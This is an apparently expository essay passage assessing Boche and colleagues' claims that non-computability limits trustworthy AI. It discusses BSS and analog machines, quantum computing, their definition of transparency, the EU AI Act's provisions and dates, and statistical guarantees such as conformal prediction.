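The earlier argument about the step function explains this, because it depends only on the fact that the machine must answer after reading finitely many fractions. Comparing those fractions exactly does not help, since the missing information is in the fractions the machine has not read.

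Exact inputs help a digital computer too. Tarski's method only calculates and compares, so a digital computer can run it if A, y and ε are exact fractions, and then approximate the solution as closely as required. For choosing between two reconstructions, the four cases are:

| Machine | Exact inputs | Approximations only |
|---|---|---|
| Digital computer | Possible for fractions | Impossible |
| BSS machine | Possible for all real numbers | Impossible |

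Boche and colleagues object that approximate inputs waste the BSS machine's main strength, which is to store and process real numbers without error. They describe the model fairly, but its advantage over a digital computer then comes from assuming that the input already has infinitely many correct digits.

In an extreme case, a BSS machine can decide the halting set because one of its built-in constants is the uncomputable number c from earlier (the sum of 2^-n over all programs n that stop). The machine doubles c and checks whether the result is at least 1, which is true exactly when program 1 stops. If so, it subtracts 1. It then doubles what remains to check program 2, and so on. Nobody can supply this constant, and even the hundredth answer depends on a binary digit worth less than 10^-30.

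The inputs to image reconstruction are not exact either. Boche and colleagues include measurement noise in their definition of the problem. And if the stored matrix differs slightly from the one that describes the real scanner, a BSS machine computes an exact solution to the wrong problem.

### Analog and neuromorphic hardware

Boche and colleagues connect the BSS machine to analog computers, which represent numbers with physical quantities such as voltages. They are particularly interested in *neuromorphic* chips, which imitate the structure of biological neural networks and can avoid much of the overhead of moving data between memory and processor. They point to work by IBM, Intel and Samsung, and suggest that such hardware may one day allow "optimal and trustworthy reconstructions" in very general circumstances. They also mention analog quantum simulation and computing with living cells.

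In the 2025 journal version of the transparency paper, Boche and colleagues describe expected energy savings as the main advantage of neuromorphic systems at present. They add that such systems can be analog, digital or a mixture. A purely digital neuromorphic chip has the same limits on what it can compute as any other digital computer, however little energy it uses.

Whether the claim holds for analog chips depends on how well the BSS machine describes them. Boche and colleagues note that analog computing has no generally accepted mathematical model comparable to the Turing machine, and that it is unclear whether anyone can build a device that handles exact real numbers. Random noise may make exact processing impossible. They add that their solver for basis pursuit may be far too slow to use, since the theorem shows only that such a solver exists.

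Noise matters most in the comparisons that the positive results rely on. Suppose a circuit holds every number to within 0.001. It cannot reliably tell a = 1.0004 from a = 0.9996, so it may print the wrong reconstruction for either value. An ordinary computer, whose 64-bit numbers carry about 16 digits, can tell them apart. Averaging readings of the voltage would help if the errors were independent, but each additional digit takes 100 times as many readings. Going from 3 digits to 16 would take about 10^26 readings, and the result would still be an approximation.

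Boche and colleagues call for models of analog computing that include error correction and can use more energy and time to gain accuracy. Such models would be more realistic. But if a machine has only finite accuracy at every moment, the argument about finitely many fractions also applies to it, so whatever it is made of, it could not compute the step function on all inputs.

The limits of the BSS machine also don't reliably show what analog devices cannot do. Boche and colleagues write in the 2022 paper that a problem no BSS machine can solve is "deemed inherently hard" and very unlikely to be solvable on any analog hardware. Square roots are a counterexample, at least if the device may approximate them. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a practical model should be able to compute such elementary functions and that the BSS machine may not capture what future analog devices can do. It says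 that an analysis of neuromorphic computing based on suitable models is "still pending".

### Quantum computers

Quantum computers, at least in their standard form, do not remove the impossibility results. In *Reliable AI*, Bacho, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) survey the two usual models, quantum circuits and quantum Turing machines, and conclude that they compute exactly the same functions as classical Turing machines. A classical program can simulate a quantum computer by tracking its state. For n quantum bits, the state is a list of 2^n complex numbers, and the program can calculate each to any accuracy if the settings of the quantum operations are computable. With 50 quantum bits, the list has about 10^15 entries, so the simulation is slow, but speed does not affect computability.

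Quantum computers can help with speed. They can factor large numbers much faster than any known classical method. The gain is smaller for searching an unsorted list, where the number of steps grows with the square root of the list's length. Bacho and colleagues conclude that the next generation of AI requires both digital and analog quantum computing to overcome theoretical limits, but by their own result, digital quantum computers can only contribute speed. For analog computing, they rely on the BSS machine, whose advantages they describe as "entirely theoretical".

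An algorithm's speed can also be hard to predict. A quantum algorithm by Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd solves some systems of linear equations very quickly, but its running time depends on the matrix's condition number, which measures how strongly the matrix can magnify relative errors. Bacho and colleagues point out that no digital program can compute this number for every matrix, and conclude that a user cannot reliably tell in advance how efficient the algorithm will be. If the matrix is known to have full rank, however, a digital program can compute the condition number from the matrix and its pseudoinverse.

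## From non-computability to trustworthiness and legal duties

The impossibility results are about correct answers, but in the transparency paper, Boche and colleagues connect them with trust. They argue that no digital system for a non-computable task can fully meet certain demands that lawmakers and the public make of AI. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on how they define transparency.

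### From visible factors to computable functions

They start from three principles in the debate on regulation:

- *Algorithmic transparency*: legislators, operators, users and other affected people can see the factors that determine an algorithm's decision.
- *Algorithmic accountability*: it is clear who answers for the harm when an algorithm's decision is faulty.
- *Right to explanation*: a person affected by a decision can learn all the relevant factors and the form they took in that case.

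The argument then has five steps:

1. Transparency comes before the other two principles. Explaining a decision applies transparency to one case, and nobody can assign responsibility without understanding how the algorithm reached its decision.
2. A mathematical description turns the problem into a function f, whose inputs include every factor that determines the outcome. Nothing else may influence the algorithm's answer.
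3. A digital machine receives a real number x through one of its many representations. The choice of representation is not a factor in the problem, so it must not influence the answer. An implementation is therefore *transparent* if any two representations of the same x lead to the same result.
4. A transparent algorithm that realizes f, meaning that it returns f(x) for every x, exists exactly when f is computable (Theorem 2.19).
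5. Reconstructing images from too few measurements is not computable if one solver must handle every matrix of a given size. So no transparent digital algorithm solves this task, and digital machines cannot guarantee trustworthiness for it.

Step 4 is a theorem, and so is the claim in step 5 that no such algorithm exists. The rest consists of definitions and judgments, which a reader can accept or reject.

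### Transparent, correct and understandable

The theorem follows from a short lemma. If an algorithm gives different results for two representations of the same x, at least one result differs from f(x), so the algorithm does not realize f. Any algorithm that realizes f is therefore transparent, and we can delete the word "transparent" from the theorem without changing its meaning. The theorem is then that an algorithm for f exists exactly when f is computable, which is the definition of a computable function. Likewise, "no transparent algorithm solves this task" means the same as "no algorithm is always right on this task".

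Transparency alone is easy to achieve. A program that prints 0 for every input is transparent under the definition, but as a solver for the step function it is wrong for every positive number. Many transparent algorithms can be offered for an uncomputable task, but each computes a function other than the required one.

A transparent algorithm can also be impossible to understand. Trained networks are computable functions, so a machine can run one transparently in this sense even if the network has billions of weights and nobody knows why it gives its answers. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Its score still depends only on the input, as the definition requires, because the label is part of the input. Boche and colleagues call a transparent implementation a "minimum requirement" and acknowledge that the black-box behaviour of deep learning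 needs further analysis.

Their condition is doubtful even as a minimum requirement for visible factors. Suppose a lender rejects applicants whose debt is at least a third of their income. Its program reads the ratio as the fraction r_7, which can miss the true value by up to 2^-7, or about 0.008. For an applicant who owes €10,000 and earns €30,000, r_7 may be 0.33 or 0.34. The program approves the loan at 0.33 and rejects it at 0.34, so it is not transparent under the definition. But the lender can show the applicant the rule, the recorded ratio and the comparison between them, which leaves nothing about the decision hidden.

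The definition therefore captures consistency more than visibility. Consistency is worth demanding, because two people in the same position should get the same decision. Rounding differences between machines, which Szász and colleagues studied, can break it in practice. The lender can fix its program by describing the task differently. Debts and incomes are whole numbers of cents, so the program can check whether three times the debt is at least the income. It will then reject this applicant every time.

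Step 1 is also open to doubt, because the law often assigns responsibility without tracing how a decision was made. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody can show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts also hold drivers responsible without knowing what happened in their brains.

### The wording of the AI Act

In the AI Act paper, Boche and colleagues write that legal requirements such as transparency and a right to explanation "may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware". They add that their notion of trustworthiness is "rather strict" and that other notions are easier to put into practice. But they present as a key finding the much broader claim that digital implementations of decisions about physical processes do not satisfy the requirements of trustworthiness.

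The definition of transparency is so strict that even a simple digital thermostat can fail it. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 20, and may do either in between. A program can guarantee this behaviour using approximate temperatures. The thermostat still fails the definition, as does the classifier that may give either label near a border, but few people would distrust it for that reason.

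The paper does not compare its definitions with the articles of the Act. Its reference for the Act is a European Parliament briefing from 2023, before the final text existed, and the transparency paper refers to an online summary. The final text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It imposes most of its duties on providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and some on *deployers*, the organizations that use them. In the version adopted in 2024, four articles come closest to the argument:

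| Article | What it requires | Stricter demand that it does not make |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Providers reduce foreseeable risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance | No risk of error |
| 13, transparency | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and the instructions state the expected accuracy and known limitations | The same output for every representation of an input |
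| 15, accuracy and robustness | The system reaches an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider declares together with the metric | Proof that every answer is correct |
| 86, explanation | A person significantly affected by certain decisions can get a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Disclosure of every factor |

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which depends on what the system is for. A provider can declare an error rate of 2% and still comply if that rate is appropriate. The probability thresholds in Article 9 would make little sense if the Act required correct answers to every input. Under Article 13, the provider of a classifier can warn deployers that labels near a border between classes are unreliable. None of these duties conflicts with the theorem that a classifier with touching classes must fail on some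 inputs.

Article 86 also requires less than the right to explanation that Boche and colleagues describe, which covers "the entirety of relevant factors". In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar right in data protection law in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet a company's duty, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. A good summary can therefore meet the duty when complete disclosure does not.

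The European Union applied a similar standard to a ban when it amended the Act in 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, prohibits certain systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. For systems built for other purposes, the ban depends partly on whether the provider has taken adequate safety measures. According to the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The provider therefore does not have to prove that the system can never produce a prohibited image.

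Many providers will probably show compliance through technical standards. Nathalie Smuha's introductory note to the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* (2025), explains that a system that follows the official harmonized standards is presumed to conform. The impossibility theorems could matter to the people who write these standards, because no digital system could meet a standard that demanded the correct class for every real-valued input, including inputs on the border between classes. A standard that sets an error rate or requires a margin avoids this problem.

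Computability is not enough for compliance either. Every classifier on fixed-size images with whole-number pixels is computable, but a deployer that uses an opaque network for this task may still be unable to give an affected person a meaningful explanation, because nobody understands the network.

### When the duties apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start at different times. The European Union postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in the Omnibus, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 9, 13 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I, which cover products such as medical devices.

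The rules apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

The Omnibus does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the article appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk start only in December 2027. Article 86 may therefore have little effect before then.

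### Guarantees for one input and guarantees on average

Computability theory deals with worst-case guarantees, which must hold for every allowed input. The thresholds in Article 9 better fit statistical guarantees, which allow errors but limit how often they occur.

The simplest statistical guarantee comes from a test set, a collection of examples with known correct answers that nobody used to train or choose the network. Suppose the network gets k of n examples wrong. If the examples are independent and come from the same source as future inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error rate is at most

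k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For 100 errors in 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this gives 1% + 1.2% = 2.2%. A more exact calculation lowers the limit to about 1.2%. This requires no mathematical definition of "cat", only that people can label the 10,000 test images.

This guarantee does not cover any particular input. A network can have an overall error rate of 1% and still be wrong half the time about a group that supplies 2% of the inputs, if it is always right about everyone else.

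*Conformal prediction*, a method developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, gives each input a set of possible labels instead of a single one. To get sets that contain the correct label at least 90% of the time, a program can do the following:

1. Set aside 999 labelled examples that played no part in training. For each, calculate a score that is high when the network considers the correct label unlikely, such as 1 minus the probability it assigns to that label.
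2. Sort the scores and call the 900th smallest q.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

If q is 0.7, the set contains every label the network assigns a probability of at least 0.3. If it assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.05 for fox, the set is {cat, dog}, and the system can prompt a person to choose.

The proof assumes that the 999 examples and the new input are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The score of the new input's correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list. With probability at least 90%, it is among the 900 smallest, and in that case the set contains the correct label. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is, but an inaccurate network tends to produce large sets.

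The computability of the task does not matter here either. If a program has only approximate scores and cannot determine whether a label's score exceeds q, it can include that label anyway, since a larger set is at least as likely to contain the correct one. The set may then depend on which approximations the program reads, so the method can fail to meet the definition of transparency while keeping its guarantee.

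The 90% is an average over possible inputs and calibration examples, so the share of correct answers can be lower among those given without human help. For example, if half of the sets contain a single label and all the errors occur among them, one in five of the answers that the system gives without human help is wrong.

The four kinds of guarantee compare as follows:

| Guarantee | Promise for a single input | What it assumes |
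|---|---|---|
| Error control | The answer is within the error bound | A full description of the task, a solver proved correct for it, and an allowed input |
| Certificate for one answer | If the check succeeds, this answer is within the error bound | A way to test answers, such as a stability estimate |
| Test-set error | None | Independent labelled examples from the same source as future inputs |
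| Conformal prediction | None, although the sets contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on average | Calibration examples and new inputs that are exchangeable |

Boche and colleagues want a guarantee for the input at hand, which statistical guarantees do not provide. Wanting one is reasonable, especially for the person whose application or scan is being processed. But statistical guarantees remain available for tasks where no worst-case guarantee exists.

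*Robots That Ask For Help* by Ren and colleagues (2023) partly answers the question of whether machines know when they don't know. Boche and colleagues cite it on this question. It uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. The robot does not detect every failure, but its designers can choose how often it should succeed on average.

### What the authors concede

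Boche and colleagues limit their own conclusions, more so in the later version of the transparency paper. In the 2024 preprint, they write that they can "formulate some general conclusions" about deep learning from their work on image reconstruction. In the 2025 journal version, they only "try to motivate" such conclusions and warn that these may not transfer to other tasks. In image reconstruction, the matrix is known and defines the correct answer, while a typical deep learning system has to learn its task from examples.

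They still take the result as a sign of a general problem, because limits appear even in such a well-behaved setting. The result is weak evidence about systems in use, such as a scanner with a single fixed matrix.

They also concede that their framework does not fit decisions under incomplete or uncertain information, where no answer is clearly right or wrong. Many decisions that the AI Act covers are like this. For example, no function gives the correct answer to whether a company should hire someone, so asking whether that function is computable makes no sense.

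Their most important concession is that human intelligence, if it is a kind of algorithm, presumably does not meet their standard either, because people have cognitive biases. AI systems without guarantees could therefore prevail by doing better than people on average. Their example is the self-driving car, which the public might accept if it were expected to reduce accidents. They add that such cars would still suffer from a "severe lack of trustworthiness", and that liability questions might prevent their use.

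A worst-case standard that both human drivers and self-driving cars fail cannot help anyone choose between them, but accident statistics can. The AI Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle law, which will have to include requirements matching the Act's Articles 8 to 15.

Collecting such statistics takes a lot of driving. Suppose human drivers cause one fatal accident per 100 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does better, its operator would need about 300 million kilometres without a fatal accident, assuming that accidents occur independently and at a constant rate. If the operator then changes the software, this evidence applies to the previous version.
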